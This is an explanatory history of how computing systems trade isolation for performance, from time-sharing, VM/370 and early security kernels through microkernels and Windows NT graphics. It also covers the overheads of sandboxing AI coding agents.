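# How computing has traded isolation for speed and taken it back, from time-sharing to AI agents

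## What isolation is and why it costs performance

In computing, isolation is the separation that stops one program or customer from reading or changing what belongs to another. An isolation boundary is the mechanism that enforces this separation. Almost every computer needs one because it runs several things at once. A phone holds a banking app and a game, for example, and a server in a data centre may hold work from hundreds of unrelated companies. A customer whose work runs on a shared machine or service is called a tenant.

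Tenants share machines mostly because it saves money. While one customer's program waits for a disk, the processor can run another customer's program, and two programs that read the same file can use one copy of it in memory. Randal (2019), in *The Ideal Versus the Real*, a history of virtual machines and containers, argues that the companies involved generally know the security risks and accept them because, for their purposes, the savings and flexibility matter more. But problems can spread from one tenant to another through anything they share.

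### The kernel and the programs it runs

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It has full access to the hardware and controls memory, devices and all running programs. Everything else runs with fewer rights. A process is a program running under those restrictions, so two open copies of the same editor can be two processes, each with its own data.

Even the most basic form of isolation is a compromise between safety and speed. The textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction* starts with a deliberately impractical design in which the kernel simulates every process, checking that each instruction is allowed before carrying it out. This would be safe but very slow. Most instructions, such as adding two numbers, are harmless and don't need the kernel's supervision, so processor designers put the checks into the hardware instead. One bit in the processor records the current mode. In user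 mode the processor blocks dangerous instructions, and in kernel mode it allows all instructions.

A separate mechanism protects memory by giving each process an address space, which is a private numbering of memory. Address 5,000 in one process and address 5,000 in another normally lead to different places in physical memory, because the processor translates every address through page tables kept by the kernel. A process cannot read memory outside its own tables because it has no address for it. Course notes from the University of San Francisco (2026) list private address spaces among three hardware-supported ideas that a modern operating system rests on, along with privilege modes and a single instruction that crosses between them in a controlled way.

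That crossing is a system call. A process that needs to read a file cannot operate the disk itself, so it puts the number of the service it needs and the details of the request in agreed places, then executes a special trap instruction. The processor saves the program's state, switches to kernel mode and jumps to an address that the kernel set when the machine started. The kernel checks the request, does the work and returns, and the processor switches back to user mode. *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) explains that the process supplies a number rather than an address because a program that could jump anywhere in the kernel might skip a permission check by landing just after it. Most operating systems offer a few hundred of these calls.

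A context switch is the change from one process to another on the same processor. Every few milliseconds, a timer interrupts the running process and gives control to the kernel, which can then save the contents of the processor's registers (its small internal stores) and load those of the next process. Some older systems, including early versions of the Macintosh operating system, instead relied on each program to hand back control, so if one fell into an endless loop, the user had to restart the machine.

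### Five boundaries, by what stays shared

All of this depends on the kernel being correct. A process that exploits a flaw in one of those few hundred calls could take over the kernel, and with it everything the kernel controls. Stronger boundaries mostly work by reducing what the isolated programs share.

| Boundary | What each side has to itself | What neighbours still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Address space | Kernel, files (subject to permissions), network devices, list of processes, hardware |
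| Container | Also its own view of files, network and users | Kernel, hardware, often the stored files underneath |
| User-space kernel | Also a program that handles its system calls | Host kernel, through a much narrower opening; hardware |
| MicroVM or full virtual machine | A complete kernel and simulated devices | Hypervisor and the host software that supports it; hardware |
| Separate physical machine | Processor, memory and local devices | Network and common services |

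Ordinary processes are fast, and existing software runs on them unchanged. *Tradeoffs for Virtualization Mechanisms* (Miemietz, 2026) describes their weakness as isolation that leaves every part of the kernel open to calls from any process, and lets processes see the same process numbers, network devices and file system. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network and users on a shared kernel. Linux builds containers from features that hide resources, cap their use and split up the administrator's powers. Engineers developed these features to manage resources and processes, and security was a later benefit, according to teaching notes from Rutgers University. The notes advise against using containers for hostile code without another layer of protection. A flaw in the shared kernel can expose every program or customer it serves.

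A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that sits between an application and the host kernel. When the application requests its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and returns it without contacting the host kernel. For requests that do need the host, gVisor makes a limited call of its own instead of passing the original through. To escape, an attacker has to defeat gVisor and then the host kernel, which share no code. However, gVisor's developers have to reimplement every kernel feature they want to offer, and programs that need a missing feature don't work.

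A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that creates VMs and keeps them apart. A program inside a VM makes its system calls to the VM's kernel, and only certain events pass control out to the hypervisor. A microVM is a VM with very few simulated devices, so it starts faster and has less code to attack. Programs do escape from VMs, and according to the Rutgers notes they usually exploit faults in how the hypervisor imitates devices such as network cards.

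It would be a mistake to read the table as a strict ranking. Randal describes containers and virtual machines as parts of a spectrum, because techniques from one turn up in the other. gVisor's *Security Model* makes the related point, admittedly from an interested party, that a VM is only as safe as the host code it exposes, and that this code can be more complicated than a simple system call. Some restricted environments don't fit the table at all. Seatbelt, the macOS mechanism for confining programs, runs on a shared kernel but enforces detailed policies there, and *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, declines to rank the two before someone has specified what the attacker can do. (A sandbox is any restricted environment for running code that is not trusted.)

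Tenants on one machine also share hardware that the usual layered diagram of these boundaries does not show. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, which tenants often share. If one tenant's activity changes how long another's memory accesses take, the second can learn something about the first by measuring the delays. A leak through timing or other physical effects, rather than through data handed over, is called a side channel. Speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed, made such leaks far more serious because it can leave traces of secret data in a cache. Tenants still share a processor under gVisor or in virtual machines, and according to its documentation, gVisor relies on the host kernel and the hardware to defend against these leaks.

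Shared storage can weaken isolation in a similar way. Linux keeps recently read file contents in spare memory, called the page cache, so that later reads don't have to wait for the disk. In *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed reads of selected files from inside ordinary containers, gVisor and several kinds of virtual machine. A fast read suggested that another tenant had recently used the same data. This timing signal appeared under every type of boundary they tried, as long as the storage route led to the same cached file on the host. It weakened or vanished when each sandbox had its own disk device or bypassed the host's cache. On a test website, they could distinguish several user and administrator actions. The information was coarse and they did not build a complete attack, but the results show that running a workload in a virtual machine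 does not by itself isolate its storage activity.

Tenants on separate physical machines can still be exposed to each other through networks and shared services. If two customers use the same login system, database or software store, a fault there affects both. gVisor's documentation acknowledges that an attacker does not need to break out of a gVisor sandbox if the sandbox can reach a vulnerable service over the network.

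### What separation costs

Crossing a boundary takes time. Soares and Stumm (2010), in *FlexSC*, measured the bare trip into the Linux kernel and back at about 150 processor cycles, or 50 nanoseconds at 3 billion cycles a second. The larger slowdown came afterwards, because the kernel's work pushes the program's data out of the caches. After one system call that wrote to a file, their test program ran more slowly for up to 14,000 cycles. How much this matters depends on how often a program makes system calls. They found that the web server Apache made one about every 3,400 instructions and the database MySQL about every 12,400, while a program that mostly does arithmetic makes hardly any.

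A simple formula gives the size of the loss when someone makes each crossing more expensive:

share of processor time lost = crossings per second × extra time per crossing

In a hypothetical example, a new safety measure adds 200 nanoseconds to each crossing. A processor that makes 200,000 crossings per second then spends 0.04 seconds of every second on the extra work, a loss of 4%. At 5,000 crossings per second, the loss is 0.1%.

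Real systems follow the formula only roughly, because the extra time per crossing varies. In early 2018 Linux developers separated the kernel's page tables from those of ordinary processes. This mitigation (a change that closes or narrows a known leak) for the processor flaw called Meltdown made the processor change tables at each crossing. *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (Gregg, 2018) reports tests of the change at Netflix. A database making 75,000 calls per second on each processor lost 5% of its performance, or about 670 nanoseconds per call. Another program, with 210,000 calls and 27,000 context switches per second, lost 25%, or roughly 1,050 nanoseconds per crossing, which was more than twice the loss Gregg's graphs had predicted. A synthetic test with only 5,000 calls per second but 100 megabytes of data in constant use lost 2.1%, or about 4,200 nanoseconds per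 call. Changing tables discards the processor's stored address translations, and a program that uses a lot of memory has more of them to rebuild. The formula is therefore useful for judging whether a slowdown will be trivial or serious, but not for predicting it to the percentage point.

Isolation also takes memory. A virtual machine needs its own kernel, which usually keeps its own cache of files that the host may already hold. For example, ten thousand sandboxes with an overhead of 5 MiB each need about 49 GiB, while at 128 MiB each they need about 1.2 TiB. The servers used in the *MettEagle* experiments (Miemietz, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) had 500 GiB each, so the lighter sandboxes would take up a tenth of one server's memory and the heavier ones would fill two and a half servers. Both overheads are plausible, since *Firecracker* (2020) reports about 3 MB for a Firecracker microVM and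 131 MB for the older, general-purpose QEMU.

An operator can recover some of this memory, and so fit more sandboxes on a machine, by letting them share a single copy of identical data. But this reopens the side channel through the page cache, and gVisor's *Resource Model* acknowledges that the way gVisor shares host memory between sandboxes does not rule out such leaks.

The third drawback of isolation is slower start-up. Miemietz and colleagues started an ordinary Linux process in roughly 200 microseconds and a container in about 70 milliseconds. A container inside a microVM took longer still. These delays don't matter for a web service that runs for weeks, but they can account for most of the time a short job takes. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a lightweight sandbox for code that AI agents write, gives the example of a Python snippet that runs for 50 milliseconds. If its container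 takes 70 milliseconds to start, more than half of the total time is spent on start-up. Operators can keep idle sandboxes ready in advance, but this increases memory use, the second drawback.

All of these overheads change, and how much they matter depends on what else the user is waiting for. In Gregg's synthetic test, a processor feature that preserves address translations when the tables change cut the loss from 2.1% to about 0.5%. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to the opening of a network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. Each reply from the language model took between 500 and 3,000 milliseconds, so neither slowdown meaningfully affected response times. A busy database running under gVisor would probably slow down noticeably.

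### Relaxing, re-tightening and the question of a cycle

Relaxing means sharing more, or checking less, to gain speed, density or convenience. Re-tightening means restoring separation by default and accepting some loss in return. These definitions alone would fit almost any change to a computer, so a change counts as re-tightening here only if it altered a default, somebody accepted a loss for it, and it lasted after the alarm that prompted it had passed.

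The default is what users get without asking. A strict mode that customers may switch on, and mostly don't, fails the test, but a protection that stays on unless an administrator turns it off can pass. The stricter default must also make people give up something, which can be speed, memory, money or a feature they liked. Separation that requires no such sacrifice counts as better engineering rather than re-tightening. The stricter default must also remain in force after the particular flaw has been repaired and public attention has moved on, so a service that closes for a weekend and reopens unchanged doesn't qualify. The re-tightening still counts if engineers later recover the lost speed with better hardware and keep the separation. Recovering speed by removing the separation is relaxing, and the same kind of evidence identifies it: a default that came to share more or check less, a gain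 that someone wanted, and a looser setting that stayed.

The question is whether computing since the 1960s has followed a cycle, in which people share more to gain speed until some event makes them restore some of the isolation. If it has, which events have that effect, and is the infrastructure for AI agents on the same course? (An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts through tools, often by writing code and running it.) As of October 2026, both sharing and stronger separation were on the market. *SideKernel* reports that many sandboxes for coding agents rely on a shared kernel, while major hosted platforms such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox use microVMs. Alternatively, there may be no cycle, only a steady fall in the overhead of separation. People would then adopt a stronger boundary once they barely noticed the overhead, and wrongly credit any incidents that happened shortly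 before. If falling overhead explains everything, stricter defaults should arrive when they barely slow anything down, whether or not anything has just gone wrong. If there is a cycle, they should cluster after incidents and arrive while the slowdown is still noticeable.

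## Time-sharing and the first security kernels, 1960s to 1991

Scientists and engineers who used a computer in the 1950s generally had the whole machine while their program ran. Creasy recalled in *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System* (1981) that they usually stayed beside it to fix any problems. With one program in memory, there was no other program to protect. But as processors got faster, the time lost between jobs became more expensive, so computer centres collected jobs into batches. This kept the machines busy, but users waited hours or days for results.

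Multiprogramming went further by keeping several programs in memory at once to fill the processor's idle moments. A faulty program could then overwrite its neighbours or the system software. According to Randal, the designers of IBM's STRETCH computer therefore required "noninterference", meaning that one program must not damage another through its errors or unduly delay it. One of them, Codd, later wrote of preventing "accidental or fraudulent" changes, so deliberate attacks were already a concern. The solution was a small kernel with privileges that other programs lacked.

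With time-sharing, users then returned to the machine, several at once. On MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System, which first ran in 1961, people typed commands at terminals while batch jobs used the remaining processor time. Hardware at the time offered little protection. Creasy wrote that most early time-sharing systems made users work in special interpreted languages or in some other restricted setting.

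### A simulated computer for each user

These restrictions were hardest on people who wrote operating systems. An operating system has to control the whole machine, and no time-sharing system could safely let a user's program do that. These developers could write code at a terminal, but to test it they needed a computer to themselves, usually at night or at the weekend.

In 1964 Creasy's group at IBM's research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, set out to give every user what looked like a complete IBM System/360. The first version, CP-40, ran from 1966 on one specially modified machine. CP-67 ran on a standard model, the 360/67, and in 1972 IBM released VM/370 for its next family of computers. By 1981 more than 2,500 of these systems were in operation.

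The Control Program, or CP, was what engineers now call a hypervisor. It ran each virtual machine, including the operating system inside it, in the processor's unprivileged mode. Ordinary instructions ran directly on the hardware. When the guest operating system tried to run a privileged instruction, the processor blocked it and passed control to CP, which reproduced the instruction's effect inside that virtual machine and let the guest continue. Most users ran a simple single-user operating system called CMS in their virtual machine. CMS let their programs use privileged instructions and even modify CMS itself, because any damage would stay inside that virtual machine. Creasy wrote that one user's experiments could not disturb a payroll job in another virtual machine.

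The group "specifically excluded" efficiency as a goal for the software, although its members always kept it in mind. Randal lists the three main sources of overhead that Goldberg, one of the early theorists of virtual machines, identified in VM/370. The hypervisor had to track the state of every virtual processor, intercept and emulate privileged instructions, and translate memory addresses for its guests. A guest's page tables mapped only to the virtual machine's simulated physical memory, so the hypervisor had to maintain another set of tables that mapped to the real memory. If the guest and the hypervisor both moved memory out to disk, they could interfere with each other and slow the system badly.

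Madnick and Donovan put the total overhead of VM/370 at 10 to 15%, as Randal reports, and thought the security worth it. They argued in 1973 that a hypervisor could be much shorter and simpler than an operating system. Karger and Safford, in *Security and Performance Trade-Offs in I/O Operations for Virtual Machine Monitors*, still call this the main reason to expect stronger isolation from a hypervisor. Donovan and Madnick (1975), in *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity*, also compared the three levels of VM/370 with the two of a conventional system. A program that defeats the operating system on a conventional system controls the whole machine, but under VM/370 it must still get past the hypervisor to reach another user.

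Some users lost far more than 15%. Dunn (1984), in a December message titled *VM/370 Security (and performance)*, recalled a 40% loss compared with running the same system directly on the hardware. One user's recollection isn't enough to reject the estimate, but losses should vary widely because they depend on how often a guest crosses into the hypervisor.

IBM's group designed VM/370 for compatibility and for testing operating systems, so it was not an early case of people accepting a slowdown for the sake of safety. Madnick and Donovan published the security argument only after VM/370 was on the market, and Creasy's history mentions no break-in that prompted the design.

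### The confinement problem

Memory protection can stop one program from reading another's memory, but it doesn't control what a program does with data it was legitimately given. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else, such as one that calculates taxes. If the program does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong answers as evidence for a complaint. If it secretly passes the data to its author, the customer will probably never know. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

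Some of the routes on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's author can read. A less obvious one is to encode a few bits in the bill the program sends, because the author gets a copy. The program can also use file locks, on a system that forbids one program to write to a file while another is reading it. Even if it is only allowed to read the file, it can hold the file open to send a 1 and leave it closed to send a 0. A second program reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. With two more files to mark when each bit is ready and when it has been received, the first program can send the second a message of any length. It can also vary how much it computes or how often it fetches memory from disk, and the second program can detect the changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, because nobody intended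 it to carry information. Noise does not close the channel, because a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be safe but impractical, because even asking the kernel to open a file is a call. Lampson proposed instead that the customer decide in advance what load the program should appear to put on the machine. The kernel would then make the program match that load by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. Lampson admitted that the overhead might be high. A customer who could tolerate some leakage could reduce the overhead by only limiting how much information could pass.

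In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Lipner, then at the MITRE Corporation, set out a way to prove that an operating system prevents leaks through storage, and suggested a scheme for channels that depend on a program's perception of time. Lipner concluded that storage leaks could be closed with little effect on efficiency, while closing the covert channel seemed to carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, *Confinement*, 2007).

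To prevent storage leaks, Lipner had endorsed a rule under which any new file takes the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replied that the rule could itself open a channel. If other users can detect that files exist, a program can send a 10-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 of them. A second rule appeared to avoid the problem by preventing detectable file creation.

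Closing timing channels sacrifices some of the money time-sharing saves, because both the savings and the leaks come from giving one job's idle time to another. Suppose a secret job and an ordinary job each own half of the processor's time, and the secret job spends 60% of its half waiting for a disk. If the kernel reserves that time, the processor stands idle 30% of the time. If the kernel gives it to the ordinary job, that job gets more done but can also detect when the secret job is waiting by measuring how much time it receives. The history site Multicians describes this choice on Multics, MIT's successor to its first time-sharing system. To close the channel, the scheduler would have had to reserve time for the more secret levels and leave the processor idle when they didn't need it. A second channel, which used the fetching of memory from disk, carried short messages about as fast as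 electronic mail.

Engineers could spend resources to close a channel, accept a slower leak, or stop sharing the component, and much of the later dispute over leaks from processor hardware was about the same choices. However, Lampson's sender is a malicious program that already holds the secret and signals on purpose. In the later attacks on caches and speculative execution, the victim is usually an honest program that leaks its secrets unintentionally, so trusting one's own software does not prevent the leak.

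### Two attempts at a secure hypervisor

Two projects tried to build virtual machine systems that could hold secrets of different classifications on one computer. Each used a security kernel, a kernel small and orderly enough for its builders to argue, and partly prove, that it enforces a stated policy.

KVM/370 was a modification of VM/370 to enforce US military secrecy rules. It began as a small research project in 1976, and implementation started in 1978 at the System Development Corporation (Gold, Linde and Cudney, 1984, *KVM/370 in Retrospect*). To keep at least half of IBM's original code, the team put a new security kernel at the bottom and ran a separate copy of the old control program above it for each classification. Many operations then had to cross first into the old control program and then into the security kernel. The untuned system ran at 10 to 50% of the speed of VM/370,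 depending on the work. Since VM/370 was itself 10 to 15% slower than the bare hardware, on Madnick and Donovan's estimate, KVM/370 ran at somewhere between 9 and 45% of the hardware's speed.

It also had the leak Lampson had predicted. Its scheduler gave processor time to whichever virtual machine needed it, so two of them could communicate by varying their demand. Schaefer and colleagues reported this in 1977, before implementation began, according to DOVES's *Communication Between Virtual Machines Using the CPU* (1999), an entry in a database of security flaws. The only remedy in the entry is to share no resources among virtual machines, which would defeat the purpose of having them.

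The second project was at Digital Equipment Corporation, whose VAX computers were smaller than IBM's mainframes. Lipner and Paul Karger thought of it in 1981, just after a security conference. In 1990, Karger, Zurko and colleagues described the nearly finished system in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*. They wanted the system to run existing VAX software and to earn an A1 rating, the highest in the US government's security rating scheme, which required a formal specification and proofs that it satisfied the security policy.

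Digital first considered writing a new secure kernel with software on top to imitate VMS, its main operating system. But that software would have cost about as much to write as VMS had, and Digital would have had to update it for every new version of VMS. A hypervisor, which imitates the processor instead, was cheaper because the processor's interface was simpler and changed less often.

A hypervisor of this kind needs the processor to block every sensitive instruction a guest tries, meaning any that reveals or changes the processor's privileged state. On the VAX, several of these instructions ran unblocked. A guest kernel could, for example, read the processor's status, which showed that the kernel was not really running in kernel mode. The team had to change the microcode, the built-in low-level program that controls how the processor carries out each instruction.

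The designers gained speed by reducing the number of crossings between guest and security kernel. VAX software operated devices by reading and writing special memory locations, and simulating this faithfully would have required the kernel to intervene at every access. Instead, a guest filled in the details of its request and made one call to the kernel per operation. The designers also gave each virtual machine a fixed amount of memory, which limited how many could run at once. They gave simplicity and speed as their reasons, but fixed allocation should also have stopped one virtual machine from signalling to another by competing for memory.

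Digital's team allocated the kernel's internal tables at fixed sizes when the machine started, to reduce leaks through storage, and used software to search the code for other covert channels. A user with a special privilege could turn the remaining defences against covert channels on or off. This gave customers some choice between more leakage and slower performance, much as Lampson had suggested.

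The VAX system ran at 30 to 90% of the speed of VMS on the bare machine, with limited tuning. That looks better than KVM/370, though the two teams measured different workloads against different baselines. On a typical day about 40 engineers and managers worked in virtual machines on the system, and Karger and colleagues called its response times adequate.

Digital then cancelled the project (Karger, 2006, *Performance and Security Lessons Learned from Virtualizing the Alpha Processor*). Slowness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 40 people did their daily work on the system. The 1990 paper predates the cancellation and can't give the reason for it, but it does describe the obstacles the product faced. It refers to a "limited market" for A1 systems, and it says performance had to justify the purchase against two alternatives that needed no new software: separate computers, or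 one computer that handled each classification in turn. The kernel ran on only five VAX models and had no support for fast networks. Running an ordinary operating system or a hardware test on the machine could invalidate its trusted state, and the owner would then have to reinstall the microcode. Besides being slow, KVM/370 had similar limitations. Administrators could not add users while it was running, and it could not run operating systems that managed their own virtual memory.

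Neither project changed what ordinary customers got by default, so neither counts as a re-tightening. Digital's project also suggests that lower overhead alone is not enough to get a stronger boundary widely adopted. Its engineers tuned the prototype to run at least ten times faster, but the company still did not bring it to market.

### Secure virtual machines and fast containers?

Randal argues that the familiar contrast between safer virtual machines and faster containers misreads the history. For the years before 1990, the argument about speed depends on what counts as an early container, and Randal chooses capability systems. In these systems, a program can use a piece of memory or another object only if it holds a capability, a protected token that identifies the object and specifies what the holder may do with it. Capability systems were often slow. In tests published in 1982, Intel's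 capability processor, the iAPX 432, was up to 95 times slower than competing processors on some benchmarks. If containers descend from these systems, their ancestors were secure but slow, while virtual machines began as a convenient way to share a mainframe.

This ancestry is debatable, however. A closer relative of Linux containers is chroot, a Unix system call from 1979 that gives a process a restricted view of the file system. Bill Joy brought it to Berkeley's version of Unix in 1982 to build different versions of the system in a separate directory, not to confine hostile programs. This history largely fits the usual account, in which containers began as a convenience with weak isolation.

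The record only partly supports Randal on security. Madnick and Donovan argued in the 1970s that virtual machines were safer than conventional operating systems, and two teams chose them as the basis for highly secure systems. But both teams had to build a new kernel underneath, so they evidently did not consider an ordinary hypervisor secure enough. Digital said it chose virtual machines because of compatibility and development cost.

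### Cheap computers with one user

Only a limited number of computers had virtual machines in 1974, when Popek and Goldberg's *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures* set out the conditions for them. Makers of the smaller machines of the 1970s, including Digital, Honeywell, HP, Intel and Xerox, often left out virtual memory or the ability to block every sensitive instruction. Digital's team found that adding the missing features later meant changing the processor.

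The economic reason for sharing was also weakening. Creasy observed that personal computers cost so little that it no longer mattered if they sat idle. Randal cites Creasy for the view that personal computers reduced interest in virtual machines, but Creasy reported thousands of VM/370 systems in use and expected the design to suit future networks of personal computers. Rosenblum and Garfinkel, writing after virtual machines had returned, add that cheaper hardware and better operating systems had made hypervisors unnecessary in the 1980s.

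This decline fits the idea of a cycle poorly. Buyers of personal computers had stopped sharing a machine altogether, rather than accepting more sharing in return for speed. Intel had started the 8086 as a crash programme to protect its market share while the iAPX 432 ran late, and the 8086's descendants, the x86 family, became the standard for personal computers and later for servers. These processors reflected the move away from sharing, in that they could not block every sensitive instruction. When engineers wanted virtual machines again in the late 1990s, they first had to work around this limitation.

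## Moving code into the kernel for speed and out again, 1985 to 2026

A personal computer has one owner but still runs many programs on one kernel. By the 1980s a typical Unix kernel contained the file systems, the network code and the drivers, the software that operates particular devices. In such a monolithic kernel, a faulty disk driver can overwrite anything in memory.

A microkernel keeps very little in privileged mode. Liedtke (1995), in *On µ-Kernel Construction*, proposed that a function belongs in the kernel only if the system could not do its job with that function outside. Under this rule, the kernel manages address spaces, threads and messages between processes. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary processes called servers, so a crash in one leaves the others' memory intact.

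The drawback of a microkernel is extra crossings into and out of the kernel. A program that reads a file under a monolithic kernel enters the kernel once and returns. Under a microkernel, the program sends a message, the kernel switches to the file server, the server does the work and replies, and the kernel switches back. This takes two trips through the kernel and two changes of address space, and more if the file server has to call a separate disk driver.

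### Why Mach was slow

The best-known microkernel was Mach, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began in the mid-1980s. Version 3.0 ran Unix as a server. When a program made a Unix system call, Mach passed it back to a small library in the program, which turned it into a message to the Unix server. In measurements on newer hardware, this process reduced a computer's speed by about 50%. Many people had believed the loss was only about 10%, but later researchers found no evidence for that figure.

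Most people blamed the messages and the crossings. *The Impact of Operating System Structure on Memory System Performance* (Chen and Bershad, 1993) tested this explanation by running thirteen programs on one model of workstation under both Mach 3.0 and Ultrix, Digital's monolithic Unix. The two systems shared an ancestor and much of their code. Chen and Bershad modified the programs and both operating systems to record every memory address they used, then used the results to simulate the machine's caches.

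Mach was not always slower than Ultrix in ordinary timed runs. A benchmark of file handling and compilation took 112 seconds under Mach and 99 under Ultrix, but the compiler gcc took 3.7 seconds to compile one small file under Mach and 4.2 under Ultrix. Ultrix made about 1.4 times as many disk requests, for reasons unrelated to kernel structure, so Chen and Bershad left the time spent waiting for the disk out of their analysis. The remaining work was heavier under Mach. The file benchmark needed 1.2 billion instructions under Mach and 870 million under Ultrix. With gcc, the processor lost an average of 0.69 cycles per instruction waiting for memory under Mach and 0.43 under Ultrix.

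Messages accounted for only a small part of the extra instructions, and switching between program and server had little effect on cache performance. Chen and Bershad warned that faster messages alone would not help much.

Their experiment measured only one microkernel, Mach, so it could not show whether every microkernel must be slow. Liedtke, who had built a rival called L3, reanalysed their data and concluded that the slowness came from Mach itself. Nearly all the additional waiting came from operating system code and data missing from the cache. Most of these extra misses occurred because the system needed more cache than the machine had. If the division into servers were to blame, the parts of the system should instead have been pushing each other out of the same cache slots. Liedtke then ruled out the Unix server and the library, which left Mach's kernel as the cause. This step is the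 weakest, because it assumes that the Unix server used the cache much as the corresponding parts of Ultrix did.

Liedtke's direct measurements are more convincing. On a 50 MHz Intel 486 processor, the simplest call to Mach's kernel took about 900 cycles, of which the hardware needed only 107. The same kind of call took 123 to 180 cycles on L3. Sending a one-byte message to another process and back took 230 microseconds on Mach and 10 on L3.

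L3 traded portability for speed. Mach's designers had put a layer between the kernel and the hardware to make the kernel easy to move to new machines. Liedtke argued that a fast microkernel has to be written for one processor, and estimated that even moving from the 486 to its compatible successor, the Pentium, would affect about half of the kernel's modules.

### Linux on a faster microkernel

Fast messages do not guarantee a fast operating system, so in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems*, Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues (1997) moved all of Linux onto L4, a newer microkernel by Liedtke, a member of the team. Linux ran as an ordinary process, and programs communicated with it by sending messages. The work took about 14 engineer-months and 6,500 new lines of code, and existing Linux programs ran unchanged.

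The team compared this system, L4Linux, with ordinary Linux and two forms of MkLinux, a version of Linux that ran on Mach. One form ran Linux as a separate process. The other ran it in kernel mode inside Mach's address space, which was faster but removed the boundary between Linux and Mach. All four systems ran on the same 133 MHz Pentium.

| System | Where Linux ran | Cycles for the shortest system call | Peak jobs per minute |
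|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | As the kernel | 223 | 130 |
| L4Linux | Separate process on L4 | 526 | 123 |
| MkLinux, in-kernel | Inside Mach's kernel | 2,050 | 95 |
| MkLinux, user mode | Separate process on Mach | 14,710 | 81 |

L4Linux lost about 5% of peak throughput, while MkLinux lost 38% when Linux ran outside the Mach kernel and 27% when it ran inside. *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* reports that L4Linux was on average 8.3% slower than ordinary Linux over all loads and took 6 to 7% longer to compile the Linux server. Most of Mach's slowness was therefore not inherent in microkernels. Moving Linux into the kernel also recovered much less speed than building a better kernel did.

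However, L4Linux did not provide the isolation that microkernels were meant to provide. The file systems, network code and drivers all stayed in one Linux server, so a faulty driver could still bring down Linux and every program that depended on it. Splitting them up would have required more messages, which the 5% figure doesn't include. In a mailing-list message, the Linux developer Molnar (1997), in *[flame] Re*, called the article "largely misleading" on related grounds, describing L4 in its current form as little more than a library for passing on system calls.

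Microkernels also faced obstacles other than speed. In *Are Virtual Machine Monitors Microkernels Done Right?*, Hand, Warfield and colleagues pointed out that a new operating system starts without any of the software written for existing ones, so microkernel teams spent much of their effort imitating Unix. They also criticised designs in which the kernel relied on an ordinary process to free memory, because the whole system could stall if that process failed. They were developing Xen, a hypervisor, so they had an interest in favouring hypervisors over microkernels. Still, their argument about software agrees with Digital's experience, since Digital's engineers had also chosen to imitate a processor rather than an operating system.

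Designers did adopt microkernels where running old software mattered less. Gernot Heiser wrote in 2016, on the blog that carries *Insecure by design*, that modern iPhones and iPads had a separate security processor running a modified L4 kernel. His group also produced seL4, a microkernel with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Design, code and proof together cost less than $400 per line of code, two to three times as much as a comparable kernel without a proof. The proof took more than 20 lines for every line of code, which is practical for a very small kernel but not for one with millions of lines.

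### Windows NT 4.0 moves graphics into the kernel

In 1996, a year before the L4 results, Microsoft had to decide whether to move more of Windows NT, its system for businesses, into the kernel. File systems and network code already ran there, but the window manager and the graphics library (GDI) ran in a separate process called CSRSS. Every program had to send its drawing requests to that process.

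Microsoft's engineers had already worked to reduce the overhead of these requests by pairing each program thread with a waiting thread in CSRSS, passing large images through shared memory and batching drawing commands. NT 4.0 nevertheless moved the window manager, GDI and the graphics drivers into the kernel. Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* explains why. A request to CSRSS and back took 60 to 70 microseconds on a 100 MHz Pentium, while a trip into the kernel took 4 to 5. After the move, PowerPoint displayed information 15 to 20% faster, and a pinball game that had been almost unplayable ran as well as on Windows 95. The change also saved 256 kilobytes to 1 megabyte of memory.

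These gains were real but narrow. The white paper mentions "potentially hundreds" of graphics calls per second. At 500 calls per second, saving 60 microseconds on each would free only 3% of the processor's time, so PowerPoint must have made thousands of calls per second or gained in other ways, such as by copying less data. Microsoft expected NT 4.0 as a whole to be about as fast as its predecessor, because its more elaborate new desktop would use up much of the improvement. Still, *The Measured Performance of Personal Computer Operating Systems* found that a single part such as the graphics system sometimes determined how fast an application ran, even when the operating systems needed very different numbers of instructions.

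The white paper said that reliability and security would not suffer. Programs still could not write to the graphics code's memory, because the processor protected the kernel from them. The paper acknowledged that a fault in the graphics code could now damage the rest of the kernel, but argued that this made no practical difference because the older version of Windows shut down anyway if CSRSS failed.

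That is a good answer to crashes, but it doesn't address attacks. A crash in the graphics code brings down the machine wherever that code runs. An attacker who takes over a process, however, gets only that process's rights, while one who takes over the kernel gets full control of the machine. The older design was not very safe either, because CSRSS was a specially privileged process. But Microsoft could have reduced those privileges later if the graphics code had stayed outside the kernel.

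### Fonts as a way into the kernel

Fonts caused some of the worst trouble. A modern font file contains small programs that describe the shape of each letter, and most of GDI's code for interpreting them ran in the kernel. Web pages and documents can carry their own fonts, so a stranger could supply data for privileged code to process.

Jurczyk (2016), a researcher on Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, counted several dozen Microsoft security bulletins about fonts over the preceding decade. The Duqu malware had used a font flaw to attack the Windows kernel. In early 2015 Jurczyk examined one part of the font code by hand and found eight flaws. Automated tests with randomly altered fonts, which began in May 2015, found another 16 within a year.

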